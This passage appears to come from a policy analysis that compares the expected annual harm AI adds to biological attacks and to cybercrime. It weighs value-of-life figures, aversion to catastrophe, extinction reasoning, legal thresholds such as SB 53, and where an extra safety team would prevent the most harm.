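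The average is the right figure for the director, because expected harm is an average over outcomes. If we keep Righetti's median probabilities but use his mean death toll, AI adds about 22,500 deaths a year, valued at roughly $200 billion. The probabilities are skewed too, since an interval from 0.15% to 12.75% extends much further above 1.05% than below it. If his simulated death tolls are roughly lognormal, the average increase is around 50,000 deaths a year, valued at more than $400 billion.

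That last figure is rough, and it depends on the upper end of a distribution that Righetti built largely from judgement. But his own assumptions clearly imply an expected harm above his headline figure of $100 billion, perhaps four times as high.

### What cybercrime costs now

The cyber estimates start from harm that already happens every day. Lukosiute and colleagues (March 2026) examined 27 earlier estimates of the global cost of cybercrime, which ranged from tens of billions to tens of trillions of dollars a year. They were wary of many figures from security companies, which gain publicity from large numbers.

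Their own estimate relies mainly on surveys in which victims report their losses. They scaled a British survey of businesses and an American survey of individuals up to the whole world, then added spending on security. Individuals lose about $200 billion a year. Businesses lose or spend on recovery another $200 billion, and prevention adds about $100 billion. The total is $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion.

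This gives some support to the critic's claim that the usual figures undercount cyber harm. The FBI's complaint centre recorded losses of $16.6 billion in 2024, about a thirtieth of the global estimate, though its figure includes only losses that people reported to that American agency. The $500 billion global estimate also leaves out business lost while systems are down, stolen intellectual property, damaged reputations, and deaths, such as those of patients a hospital could not treat during an attack.

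However, the total includes a lot of fraud in which the criminal persuades a victim to send money without breaking into a computer. Lukosiute and colleagues include fraud partly because criminals often use stolen data to commit it. A team that tests whether models can write exploits would prevent only some of those losses.

If cybercrime costs $500 billion a year, a rise of 20% adds $100 billion, and a rise of 2% adds $10 billion. Lukosiute and colleagues leave the size of AI's effect to later research, so neither figure is a forecast. They chose 20% because some developers treat $100 billion of damage as a reason for stronger safeguards. They also warn that cybercrime data are too incomplete to show such a rise directly.

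### How much AI might add

Two other models estimate AI's effect on cyber harm. In the narrower one, Halstead and Righetti conclude that if AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to write elite exploits, worms like WannaCry would plausibly cause billions of dollars in additional damage a year.

They also surveyed a small group of security experts and forecasters. With this ability widely available, the median estimate of the chance that at least one worm would cause $10 billion of damage in 2026 roughly tripled. Median expected damage from all such worms rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars a year. If the new total were $30 billion, AI would account for $15 billion to $24 billion of it.

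Anterola and colleagues divide the $500 billion among ten kinds of attack that cover nearly all cybercrime, from phishing to sabotage of critical infrastructure. They then estimate how much harm public access to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add to each. For phishing, they start from 80 million attempts a year and assume that AI adds 20%, or 16 million. If 12% of those succeed and each costs the victim $10,000, the added harm is $19.2 billion. Across all ten kinds, they estimate the added harm at $67.9 billion a year, equivalent to a 14% rise in cybercrime.

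Most of that total does not depend on the hacking ability that made Mythos famous. Phishing, fraud, common malware and ransomware against small firms account for $49.65 billion. Break-ins at larger companies add $18 billion, and the most sophisticated attacks add $0.25 billion. The $18 billion estimate takes into account the model's success on the AI Security Institute's simulated network. By the same method, a model that could not complete the simulated attack would still cause about $49.9 billion of harm.

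Anterola and colleagues fitted their untested starting figures to the $500 billion total, so the large share for phishing and fraud reflects their choices rather than a finding. They assume that 60% of break-ins at larger companies succeed, a rate taken from the simulated network. They also multiply the chances of success at each stage of such an attack and get 8.4%, but they don't resolve the discrepancy. Using 8.4% would reduce the $18 billion to about $2.5 billion.

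The total also doesn't subtract the harm from attacks that AI helps to stop. It would fall to $43.1 billion if defenders' use of AI cancelled half of the added harm from the simpler attacks, and to about $18 billion if it cancelled all of that harm.

The estimate also omits any increase in existing attackers' success rates, which makes it too low. It covers only the additional attempts, but a criminal who already sends phishing emails can use AI to write better ones. If existing attackers reached the success rates that Anterola and colleagues assume for new attempts, that would add roughly $97 billion across phishing, fraud, malware, ransomware and data theft. The total would then be about $165 billion, a 33% rise in cybercrime.

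Under their assumptions, AI could raise the cost of cybercrime by about 4% to 33%, depending on how defenders and existing criminals use it. A 20% rise is within that range, but nobody has observed one.

### The comparison

The two harms are almost equal on the published central figures. Righetti estimates 12,000 additional deaths, which come to $105 billion a year at the value he assigns to each death, and a 20% rise in cybercrime costs $100 billion. A 21% rise in cybercrime would match the biological scenario.

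Lukosiute and colleagues singled out 20% because it reaches $100 billion, so this tie is not evidence that the two risks are equal. Both figures are also conditional. The biological figure assumes that AI gives an extra 10% of graduates a skill that no published trial has shown it to give, and that developers add no safeguards. The cyber figure assumes a rise that nobody has measured. To compare the risks as they stand, the director would have to multiply each figure by the chance that its condition holds. For example, if the chance were 30% for the biological condition and 60% for the cyber condition, the figures would be about $32 billion and $60 billion.

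The comparison also covers only one narrow kind of biological attack but nearly all cybercrime. Righetti leaves out organised groups, states, accidents and agents that don't spread, and he says his estimate is better seen as a lower bound on biological risk. His dollar figure also counts only deaths, not economic losses. The International Monetary Fund expected COVID-19 to cost the world $13.8 trillion in output, which is less than $1 million for each of the roughly 15 million deaths in the pandemic's first two years. Adding economic losses of that size per death would raise the biological figure by about a tenth.

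It is fairer to compare a narrow biological scenario with a narrow cyber one. Lone attackers with a virus add about $100 billion a year in expected harm in Righetti's model, while computer worms add between a few billion dollars and a few tens of billions. On these figures, the biological scenario is several times worse, and perhaps tens of times worse. The critic's case in dollars therefore depends mostly on the volume of ordinary crime.

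### What reverses the order

The central figures are so close that cutting any one of the biological factors by more than 5% would put cyber ahead. Examining how far each input could reasonably move is more useful than ranking the risks by these figures.

| Change to the central case | Biology, $ billion a year | Cyber, $ billion a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 105 | 100 |
| AI makes nobody more willing to attack | 57 | 100 |
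| Reviewers' medians replace Righetti's | 53 | 100 |
| Mean death toll replaces the median | 197 | 100 |
| Means replace medians throughout | about 440 | 100 |
| AI also helps to find new viruses | 440 | 100 |
| Cybercrime now costs $100 billion | 105 | 20 |
| Cybercrime now costs $1 trillion | 105 | 200 |
| AI raises cybercrime by 14% | 105 | 68 |
| AI raises cybercrime by 33% | 105 | 165 |

Cyber has the higher expected harm if AI doesn't attract new attackers, if the reviewers are closer to the truth than Righetti, or if cybercrime is much larger than the central estimate. But in those rows it is only about twice as high as biology's. In some other rows, biology's expected harm is four or five times as high as cyber's, and one of these rows uses the same scenario with averages instead of medians.

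Willingness to attack could change the result most, because its interval spans a factor of a hundred, and its effect depends on skill. Expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year when Righetti raises only the graduates' laboratory success, to 10%, and below 33,000 when he raises only their willingness, to one per million. When he raises both, expected deaths exceed 100,000 a year. Changing one factor at a time can therefore leave out most of the expected deaths.

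The death toll per epidemic matters nearly as much, and it depends heavily on the worst case. Historical data suggest an average between 1 million and 4.5 million deaths, but excluding epidemics that kill more than 100 million people lowers the range to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million. Suppose one engineered epidemic in a hundred killed 230 million people, the equivalent of the 1918 influenza today. That would add 2.3 million deaths to the average and nearly double the biological figure. A director who thinks no lone attacker could cause such an epidemic should leave it out of the average, but one who takes the possibility seriously should put biology further ahead.

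Biological and cyber harm differ much more at the upper ends of their intervals than in the middle. In Righetti's AI scenario, the upper end is 305,000 expected deaths a year, compared with 35,000 without AI. The difference of 270,000 deaths is valued at about $2.4 trillion. At the upper end of its interval, a 20% rise in cybercrime costs $200 billion, so the added biological harm is about twelve times larger. At the lower ends, the added cyber harm is larger, at $20 billion, because AI adds only about 1,000 expected deaths a year, valued at $9 billion.

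This contrast somewhat overstates how much better we know the cyber harm. The biological interval includes uncertainty about AI's effect, while the cybercrime interval covers only the present cost, and the comparison holds the 20% fixed. Including uncertainty about AI's effect would widen the interval for the cyber figure. But for that figure to reach $2.4 trillion, AI would have to more than triple cybercrime costs of $1 trillion a year, and nothing in the evidence suggests that it will.

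If expected harm decides which risk comes first, these models put biology modestly ahead, mostly because a few very bad possible outcomes raise its average harm. That result depends on guesses about how many people want to cause an epidemic and on the monetary value assigned to a life.

### What a death is worth

Righetti's figure of $8.75 million is a *value of statistical life* taken from FEMA, the US disaster agency. Economists derive such values from what people will pay to reduce their own small risks of death. If each of 100,000 people would pay $87.50 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $8.75 million to prevent one expected death.

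At the central figures, the ranking of the two risks reverses at a value of about $8.3 million per death. Righetti's value is only slightly above that, and other reasonable choices fall on either side. The web summary of his report differs from the full text, giving about 10,000 deaths and $120 billion, or $12 million per death. Applying the same method to what people in poorer countries pay for safety would give a much lower value, because they have less to spend. Most victims of a global epidemic would live outside rich countries. Many people would refuse to count their deaths for less, which is an ethical judgement that can't be derived from the calculation.

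Laws, safety frameworks and surveys give other pairings of deaths and dollars. California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Anterola and colleagues report that New York's RAISE Act uses the same two numbers. OpenAI defines harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The survey by Saeri and colleagues paired a million deaths with $100 billion at its catastrophic level.

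Dividing the dollars by the deaths in each pair gives wildly different prices:

| Source | Implied price per death | Value of 12,000 deaths | Equivalent rise in cybercrime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saeri and colleagues | $100,000 | $1.2 billion | 0.24% |
| Righetti, using FEMA's value | $8.75 million | $105 billion | 21% |
| SB 53 | $20 million | $240 billion | 48% |
| OpenAI | about $100 million | $1.2 trillion | 240% |

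The highest price is a thousand times the lowest. With OpenAI's pair, cybercrime would have to more than triple to match Righetti's scenario, whereas a rise of 0.25% would be enough with the survey's pair, making the biological harm almost negligible by comparison.

None of these pairs should be used as an exchange rate between deaths and dollars. SB 53, for example, tests the two separately, so an incident that killed 51 people and did no damage would pass its threshold, while one that killed 40 people and did $900 million of damage would not. An exchange rate would add the harms together and rank the second incident as worse, at $20 million per death or almost any other price. SB 53's two numbers mark where an incident becomes serious enough for the law to cover it. They don't imply that legislators would accept 50 deaths to save $1 billion.

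The pairs are also worded too loosely to divide precisely. SB 53 and OpenAI count serious injuries together with deaths, and "thousands" and "hundreds of billions" are not exact quantities. Saeri and colleagues concede in a footnote that their categories of harm may not be equivalent at each level. The survey's scale supports this, since the top of a lower level, "substantial", implies a price of about $1 million per casualty, ten times the price at the catastrophic level.

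Righetti argues that his scenario meets OpenAI's definition of severe harm. The number of deaths clearly does, but $105 billion falls short of "hundreds of billions". He also compares expected harm per year with a definition of actual harm. In his scenario, about 99 years in 100 pass without an epidemic, and in the remaining year far more than 12,000 people are likely to die.

Anterola and colleagues measure biological harm in casualties and cyber harm in dollars, to avoid adding a disputed dollar value for each death to an already uncertain estimate. That works for setting a separate threshold in each field. Comparing the two fields in dollars also treats different kinds of loss as equivalent. Stolen money passes from the victim to the thief, whereas nobody gains from a death. A director who thinks stolen money should count for less than destroyed wealth has a further reason to favour biology.

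But the director has only one team to place, and either choice implies a dollar value for preventing a death. If the central figures were right and the team could remove the same share of either harm, choosing cyber would mean that preventing a death is worth less than about $8.3 million to the director.

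## How much extra weight the worst case deserves

On the central estimates, AI adds roughly $100 billion a year of expected harm in each field. Defenders of biological priority would break this near-tie with their third premise, which is that effort should follow the worst case, or an expected harm determined mostly by the worst case, and biology's worst case is far deadlier than cyber's.

But an expected-harm figure already includes the full severity of the worst case, multiplied by its probability. Anyone who wants the worst case to break the tie has to argue either that the estimates omit part of it or that it deserves more weight than its probability gives it. An omission would be an arithmetic error, but adding weight is a moral choice, and the director would have to say how much to add.

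### When the tail is most of the total

Under risk-neutral expected value, a 1% chance of a million deaths is as bad as 10,000 certain deaths. Rare events can still make up most of the total expected harm, as the economist Martin Weitzman argued about climate change in 2009. If probability falls more slowly than harm rises, each step towards more extreme outcomes adds more expected harm than the step before. Very unlikely amounts of warming could then outweigh all the likelier ones, and the total depends heavily on how bad one assumes the worst outcome could be.

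Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, apply similar reasoning to biological attacks. Earlier research on chemical and biological terrorism suggested that an attack with ten times as many casualties is only about three times less likely. Larger attacks therefore contribute more expected deaths, not fewer. On this pattern, the chance that an attack kills more than $x$ people is $x^{-0.5}$. If no attack can kill more than $M$ people, the average death toll per attack is

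$$1 + \int_1^M x^{-0.5}\,dx = 2\sqrt{M} - 1$$

With $M$ at 5 billion, the average is about 141,000 deaths. Attacks that kill more than 100 million people account for 93% of it, although only one attack in 10,000 is that large. If no attack could kill more than 100 million, the average would fall to 20,000.

The formula fits the historical record badly. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assume one attack a year, but of the 42 bioterrorism incidents they cite between 1972 and 2014, only the anthrax letters killed anyone. The formula covers only attacks that kill at least one person, so excluding the others would cut the expected deaths about fortyfold. It also extrapolates from attacks with at most thousands of casualties to one that kills 5 billion people. Millett and Snyder-Beattie call this extrapolation "naive" and offer it as a rough guide to orders of magnitude.

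Righetti's model of lone attackers has the same feature to a lesser degree. Using averages instead of medians makes the estimate of AI's added harm perhaps four times as large. A director who believes those averages has a reason to choose biology even without giving catastrophes special weight.

The same is true of much rarer disasters. *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes* uses standard cost-benefit analysis to argue that the US government should spend more on preventing events that kill at least 5 billion people. A one-in-a-million chance per year of such an event means 5,000 expected deaths a year, or about $44 billion at Righetti's value per death. But it is hard to know whether the chance is one in a million or one in a billion.

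### What aversion to catastrophe adds

Many people think a million deaths in one disaster are worse than a million deaths in separate accidents. To see what this view implies, suppose one risk costs exactly $100 billion every year. Another has a 0.9% chance each year of costing $11.1 trillion and otherwise costs nothing, so its expected harm is also about $100 billion. In Righetti's model, AI adds 0.9 percentage points to the yearly chance of an epidemic, and $11.1 trillion is equivalent to about 1.3 million deaths at the dollar value he assigns to each life.

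Now suppose the badness of an event is its harm raised to a power $a$. If $a$ is 1, an event with ten times the harm is ten times as bad. If $a$ is 1.2, it is about 16 times as bad. With $p$ as the probability of the rare event and $H$ as the expected harm, the rare risk counts

$$\frac{p\,(H/p)^a}{H^a} = p^{\,1-a}$$

times as much as the certain one.

| Power $a$ | Weight of the rare risk | Weight if its probability is ten times lower | Single event as bad as ten that kill 1 million each |
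|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 10 million deaths |
| 1.2 | 2.6 | 0.26 | 6.8 million deaths |
| 1.5 | 10.5 | 1.05 | 4.6 million deaths |
| 2 | 111 | 11 | 3.2 million deaths |

Mild aversion, with a power of 1.2, puts the rare risk well ahead. But if the evidence for the 0.9% is weak and the true figure is a tenth of that, the rare risk counts only about a quarter as much as the certain one. The director would then need a power of about 1.5 for the two to count equally.

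The last column of the table shows the drawback of aversion. At 1.5, one epidemic that kills 4.6 million people is as bad as ten epidemics that kill 10 million in total. A director with this view would let up to 5.4 million more people die to avoid having all the deaths in one event. The additional victims could fairly ask why their deaths count for less. People whom cybercrime is certain to harm, such as patients in a hospital that has lost its records or pensioners who have lost their savings, could make the same complaint.

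Defenders of biological priority can rightly reply that people at risk from a pandemic have claims too. Someone with a small chance of dying has a real interest in reducing it, even if nobody can say in advance who the victims will be. But this only shows that the risk should count in proportion to its size, as it does when $a$ is 1.

A better reason for aversion comes from economics. Losing a given amount of money hurts people more when they are already poor, so one huge loss reduces welfare more than many small ones with the same total. But the effect is small here. A loss of $11.1 trillion is roughly a tenth of what the world produces in a year. On the common assumption that welfare rises with the logarithm of income, losing a tenth of everyone's income is only about 5% worse than the sum of many tiny losses. A much more cautious assumption makes it about 17% worse, which is still far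 below 2.6 times. However, the calculation treats the loss as money taken evenly from everyone, whereas an epidemic also kills people and harms some more than others.

Large disasters also do harm that small ones don't. Hospitals run out of beds, and governments may stop functioning. This harm belongs in the estimate of the event's total harm. If the director includes it there and also raises the total to a power, it counts twice.

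*Preventing catastrophic pandemics*, by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, argues more specifically that the most severe biological disasters are disproportionately harmful because they could endanger civilisation. If so, the extra weight should be close to zero for most disasters and rise steeply for those that threaten collapse. The epidemic in the worked example would not qualify, since COVID-19 killed more than ten times as many people in two years without causing collapse.

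The legal scholar Cass Sunstein defends a narrower principle. He thinks special measures against catastrophic harms can be reasonable even when nobody can estimate the probability reliably. He objects to a general rule of precaution because precautions create risks of their own, so a rule against taking risks would forbid them too. Strict filters on biology questions fit his narrower principle well, but they are also an example of the problem with the general rule, since they can slow vaccine research.

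Sunstein's principle is less useful to the director for the next team. A national blackout that caused $100 billion in damage would also be catastrophic, and its probability is at least as uncertain. The principle supports some protection against both disasters but doesn't rank them.

### Counting future generations

Extinction would kill everyone alive and prevent every later generation from existing. If those future lives count, a tiny chance of extinction could outweigh both risks in the worked example.

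Millett and Snyder-Beattie estimated how much difference this makes. They imagine spending $250 billion over a century to bring health systems everywhere up to international standards. Drawing on a World Bank estimate for pandemics, they assume that this would cut deaths from biological attacks by 20%. They assume only a 1% cut in extinction risk, because anyone trying to cause extinction would probably design the disease to defeat medical defences. The cost per life-year saved is then

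$$\frac{C}{N \times L \times R}$$

where $C$ is the cost, $N$ the expected number of events in a century, $L$ the life-years lost in each and $R$ the share of the risk removed. For extinction, they put $L$ at about $10^{16}$ life-years, which is 10 billion people living for another 1.6 million years, rounded down.

"Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity" gives three estimates of the chance of human extinction. The first comes from an informal survey at a 2008 conference in Oxford, where the median participant gave a 2% chance that an engineered pandemic would cause extinction by 2100. The second starts from the risk that research on dangerous pathogens causes a pandemic, through an accident or misuse, and assumes that one such pandemic in 10,000 ends humanity. The third extrapolates from past terrorism and wars.

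| Threat | Expected number in a century | Cost per life-year saved |
|---|---|---|
| Attack that kills 10,000 to 100,000 people | 1 | $250,000 to $2.5 million |
| Extinction, from the survey | 0.0005 to 0.02 | $0.13 to $5 |
| Extinction, from pathogen research | 0.0000016 to 0.00008 | $31 to $1,600 |
| Extinction, from terrorism and war | 0.00005 to 0.00014 | $18 to $50 |

Even on the least favourable estimate, reducing extinction risk is more than a hundred times as cost-effective as reducing the risk of smaller attacks. But the highest and lowest probabilities differ by a factor of about 12,500, and the conclusion holds across that range only because $10^{16}$ is so large.

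The result is much weaker if most of that future is left out. Millett and Snyder-Beattie repeat the calculation with a discount rate, which makes each later year count for less. At 5% a year, the model based on the survey puts the cost at $1,300 to $52,000 per life-year, still below the $100,000 that they treat as reasonable for health spending in rich countries. The range is $330,000 to $16 million for the model based on pathogen research, and $190,000 to $500,000 for the one based on terrorism and war. They concede that ordinary health care would be a better purchase under those two models. They still think the worst attacks deserve priority over small ones, but the discounted range for pathogen research overlaps with the undiscounted range for attacks that kill tens of thousands.

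The philosopher David Thorstad has argued that such estimates are often inflated because they ignore other ways humanity might end. Preventing extinction by disease this century is worth 1.6 million years only if nothing else causes extinction soon afterwards. If all other causes together carried a 10% chance of extinction per century, humanity could expect to last about another thousand years, and each extinction cost in the table would be about a thousand times higher. For terrorism and war, the cost would rise from $18–$50 to $18,000–$50,000.

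The more grave dangers humanity faces, the less anyone gains by removing one of them. This is a problem for people who think there are many such dangers. They can reply that the danger is temporary, and that a civilisation that survives the next century or two will be much safer. That may be right, but it is another prediction with little evidence behind it, and the huge value of preventing extinction depends on it.

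The table also jumps from attacks with at most 100,000 deaths to extinction, leaving out the kind of event that worries the director most. If we put Righetti's AI scenario, with its 14,000 expected deaths a year, into the same formula, the $250 billion programme saves life-years at about $18,000 each. With his estimate of 2,000 expected deaths a year in a world without AI, the cost is about $125,000 per life-year, above the $100,000 benchmark for health spending. So if AI raises the risk as much as he estimates, preventing pandemics can be a good use of money even if one counts no future generations. Millett and Snyder-Beattie want more research on the size of the risks before anyone commits large sums on such unreliable evidence, and they do not recommend spending everything on extinction risks.

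### When tiny probabilities take over

Reasoning about extinction can make a tiny reduction in risk outweigh every other concern. On the lowest estimate for pathogen research, the $250 billion programme would reduce the yearly chance of extinction by about one in six billion. Multiplied by $10^{16}$ life-years, that is worth 1.6 million life-years a year, or 32,000 lives of fifty years each. By this reasoning, the programme is worth more than twice as much as preventing all 12,000 deaths a year that AI adds in Righetti's scenario. Yet the estimate depends on one pandemic in 10,000 ending humanity, an assumption Millett and Snyder-Beattie call "somewhat arbitrary".

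The general view, which philosophers call *fanaticism*, holds that for any certain benefit and any probability above zero, there is some larger benefit for which it would be better to gamble at that probability. Wilkinson (2022), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, illustrates it with a choice between two charities. A $2,000 donation to one is certain to prevent a death from malaria. The other does speculative physics that has a tiny chance of allowing infinitely many happy lives in the distant future. The physics has the higher expected value even if its chance of success is one in $10^{100}$.

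Most people find this absurd. Wilkinson replies that our intuitions about small probabilities are poor. In one study, mock jurors were as likely to convict when fingerprint evidence had a false-positive rate of one in 100 as when the rate was one in a million. In another, many people thought an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk.

He also argues that rejecting fanaticism has worse consequences than accepting it. Suppose someone offers to swap a guaranteed benefit for one that is ten times as large and 99% as likely. The swap looks attractive, and so does each later swap on the same terms. But after a thousand swaps, the chance of getting anything is about one in 23,000. The only way to avoid this is to refuse one of the swaps, even though each looks as good as the one before.

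One way to stop the sequence is to cap how much total value can count, so that each extra life adds less as the total approaches the cap. But the total presumably includes everyone who has ever lived, so the right choice of charity today could depend on how well people lived in ancient Egypt. Wilkinson thinks this is harder to accept than fanaticism, and he has since defended the argument against critics in *Egyptology and Fanaticism*. Another way is to ignore probabilities below some cut-off. Choices then depend on differences nobody could detect, and the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of his paper notes that people would sometimes need infinitely precise probabilities to know what to do.

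According to a forum summary of *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney argues that we can hold a middle position, rejecting the rule against such gambles without accepting that we must take them. On his view, some pairs of options have no correct ranking. A director who agreed could choose either risk without making a mistake, so the view offers little help with a staffing decision.

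The director can compare epidemics with cybercrime without settling this debate, because a yearly chance of 0.9% is not tiny. Many households insure against less likely fires. If the new team removed only 1% of this risk, it would have about a one in 11,000 chance each year of preventing an epidemic. Fanaticism becomes a problem when the argument for biology relies on extinction, because the probabilities are then a million times smaller and the value at stake has no obvious limit.

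### Discounting weak evidence

In the worked example, dividing the probability by ten reversed the order, but ten was an arbitrary choice. A more principled discount starts from what the director would have believed before seeing the estimate. If the estimate is surprising and comes from an unreliable method, the director should adjust that belief only part of the way towards it. Statisticians call this shrinking an estimate towards a prior.

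Suppose the long record without a man-made pandemic had led the director to expect AI to add 0.1% to the yearly chance of one, while the estimate from Righetti's model is 0.9%. If both are noisy measurements of the same quantity and equally reliable, a reasonable compromise is their geometric mean, 0.3%. That is a third of the model's figure, so at a power of 1.2 the rare risk would count about 0.86 times as much as the certain one. If the director instead thinks one of the two figures is correct but can't tell which, the figure to use is their average, 0.5%, and the rare risk counts 1.4 times as much. With such mild aversion, the ranking depends on how the director combines the two estimates, a choice most directors wouldn't notice they were making.

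Shrinking an estimate can go too far. An expert who says 0.9% may already have allowed for the possibility that the risk is negligible, so discounting the figure again would count that doubt twice. Doubt can also raise an estimate. Millett and Snyder-Beattie point out that this is usually the effect of doubting a claim that a catastrophe is extremely unlikely, because the claim was the reason for thinking the risk was low. If a model gives a chance of one in a billion, and there is a 1% chance that the model is wrong and the real figure is one in 10,000, the overall chance is about one in a million.

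Any discount for weak evidence should also apply to the cyber figure, which is treated as certain in the worked example although it rests on a guess about how much AI raises cybercrime. If the director discounts only the biological estimate, the comparison will be biased toward cyber.

### One catastrophe or a million small losses

The worked example treats the certain loss as a single event of $100 billion a year, but cybercrime consists of a huge number of separate crimes. Suppose there are a million crimes of $100,000 each, and the director applies the power of 1.2 to each one. Together they then count for only about 6% as much as the single loss did, and the rare epidemic counts about 41 times as much as all the crimes combined, up from 2.6 times. For someone averse to catastrophe, the choice of what counts as one event can matter more than the degree of aversion.

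The definitions in laws and safety frameworks often determine how much extra weight the worst case gets. California's SB 53 (2025) counts harm towards a catastrophic risk only if it arises "from a single incident". In the model by Anterola and colleagues, a successful phishing attack costs $10,000, a hundred-thousandth of the law's $1 billion threshold. They acknowledge that most of the cyber harm they calculate comes from small events that fall far short of a catastrophe by that definition.

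SB 53 also treats biological and cyber misuse differently. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a law firm's summary, explains that the law's definition of catastrophic risk covers a model that helps someone create or release a biological weapon, but for cyberattacks it covers a model that acts without "meaningful human oversight". A cyberattack in which a criminal closely supervises the model would therefore seem to fall outside the definition, even if it did more than $1 billion of damage.

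Details of the definition changed during drafting. A California Assembly analysis of an earlier version gives a threshold of 100 people, twice the final number, and refers to damage to "rights in money or property", which describes fraud more directly than the final wording does. These changes seem to come more from negotiation than from a theory about how bad large events are.

OpenAI's condition that a harm must be either instantaneous or impossible to remedy has a similar effect, at least on paper. But the company's High level for cyber includes models that remove bottlenecks to scaling up attacks, so its framework partly accounts for volume. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further by listing "enabling large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks" as a systemic risk. Lukosiute and colleagues argue that this could include a large increase in smaller attacks.

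Some researchers think the focus on single events may create a "blind spot". Cybercrime costs hundreds of billions of dollars a year, more than ten times the cost of any single attack in their comparison. As the losses add up, they could also change how society works by using up defenders' resources and making people less willing to trust anything online.

Some of the worst harm does not appear in the dollar figures. Lukosiute and colleagues cite United Nations estimates that criminals may be holding around 120,000 people in Myanmar and 100,000 in Cambodia and forcing them to run online scams. AI could reduce this harm by replacing the captives, or increase it by making each of them more profitable. A definition that requires a single incident with 50 victims would probably exclude it in either case.

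Defenders of the single-incident rule can reply that society already has ways to deal with ordinary crime. Police investigate it, banks refund some victims, and insurers can require their customers to improve security. Companies and others spend about $200 billion a year on cybersecurity, and the firms that sell it have strong commercial reasons to develop better defences against AI, while no comparable market protects people from a new pandemic.

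This is a good reply for large companies in rich countries. It is weaker for small businesses, hospitals, local governments and poorer countries, which Lukosiute and colleagues expect to benefit less from AI defences. If AI protects the strongest targets and exposes the weakest, criminals may switch to the weakest. The reply also concerns who should deal with a harm, which is separate from how bad the harm is.

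There is also a practical argument for the rule. Pannu and colleagues write that testing a model for every possible biological accident or misdeed would be infeasible, and that restricting everything dangerous would sacrifice too much scientific knowledge. The same is true of cyber. SB 53's $1 billion threshold is only 0.2% of what cybercrime costs in a year, so if the law applied it to yearly totals, almost any model useful to criminals would create a catastrophic risk. Such a law would be very demanding. Anterola and colleagues calculate that a developer with a model like Mythos Preview would have to reduce criminals' effective access to about 1.5% of what public release allows to stay below $1 billion a year, though they describe the figure as illustrative.

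That is an argument for a higher yearly threshold, such as $100 billion, not for ignoring yearly totals. The single-incident rule is a reasonable way for a law to identify emergencies, but when it is used to weigh harms, the result depends mostly on how an incident is defined. A worm that damages ten thousand companies counts as one incident because the code spreads by itself. If ten thousand criminals did the same damage with the same AI model, each attack would count separately and probably none would reach the threshold. In both cases, the developer made one decision, to release the model.

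A director dividing up staff should therefore count accumulated losses. The director can fairly reduce that total to account for the work that police, insurers and security companies already do, as long as the reduction is explicit and supported by some evidence. Counting only single incidents would exclude most of the $100 billion on the cyber side, leaving mainly large attacks such as worms. Biology would then easily come first, but only because of that exclusion.

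## Where a further unit of effort prevents more harm

Assigning another team to a large risk is worthwhile only if that team can reduce it. The fourth premise of the case for biological priority is that developers' effort reduces biological risk at least as much as the same effort would reduce cyber risk. This premise concerns the effect of one more team, which can be very different from the average effect of existing teams.

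Suppose two risks each have an expected harm of $100 billion a year (the figures here are invented). For the same money, a new team could remove 30% of the first or 5% of the second. Although the risks are equally large, the team would prevent $30 billion of harm a year by working on the first and $5 billion by working on the second.

That advantage shrinks as more teams work on the first risk. If each team removes 30% of what remains, the second team prevents $21 billion of harm a year, the third about $15 billion and the sixth about $5 billion. A seventh would prevent only $3.5 billion, so it should work on the second risk instead.

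Because of diminishing returns, an additional team can prevent more harm by working on the smaller of two risks. Suppose that, with no teams working on them, one risk would cause an expected $150 billion of harm a year and another $50 billion, and that each team removes 30% of the harm that remains. If the larger risk already has four teams and the smaller has none, a fifth team on the larger risk would prevent about $11 billion a year, while a first team on the smaller one would prevent $15 billion.

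Returns to further effort can also rise. If attackers can choose between two equally helpful AI models, filtering only one prevents almost no harm, because they will use the other. Filtering the second as well then prevents a great deal of harm.

The next team prevents more harm in cyber than in biology if

$$\frac{r_{\text{cyber}}}{r_{\text{bio}}} > \frac{H_{\text{bio}}}{H_{\text{cyber}}}$$

where $H$ is the expected harm that AI adds in each field, after existing safeguards, and $r$ is the share of it that the team would remove. On the central estimates of $105 billion and $100 billion, which assume no safeguards, cyber wins if the team would remove a share just 5% larger there. If the director replaces Righetti's medians with averages, the biological figure is about $440 billion, and the share would have to be more than four times as large. Nobody appears to have measured $r$ in either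 field, so the director has to judge it from how the safeguards work and what other people are already doing.

### How much of the harm a developer can reach

A developer's safeguards prevent an attack only if the attacker would have used that developer's model and cannot get equally good help elsewhere. This excludes much of the cyber total. Anterola and colleagues estimate that a model as capable as Mythos Preview adds about $68 billion a year to cybercrime, but that a weaker model that could not complete the simulated attack would still add about $50 billion. If criminals can get the weaker model from someone else, filters on the strongest one can affect only the remaining $18 billion. Removing 30% of that would reduce the $68 billion by about 8%.

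A bioengineer writing in War on the Rocks, an online security magazine, argues that stronger safeguards on frontier models would do less to prevent biological threats than cyber threats. The models that matter most for designing a pathogen are specialised ones that predict how proteins fold or generate whole genomes. Their makers trained them with a fraction of a frontier developer's resources, and a filter on a chatbot does not affect them.

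This objection is strong for new pathogens and weaker for known ones. In Righetti's main scenario, science graduates build a virus about as difficult to make as influenza, and chatbots provide the explanation and troubleshooting they lack. Less skilled people may also come to operate the specialised tools through frontier models. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) reports that RAND researchers have been studying how AI agents lower the expertise such work requires. If a would-be attacker needs an agent to run the design tool, the agent's developer regains some control.

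Developers can also watch for misuse. The War on the Rocks article mentions five cases, which Anthropic made public, in which people hid their locations while trying to get Claude to help make pathogens or toxins more dangerous. Anthropic could detect them only because they were using its own service.

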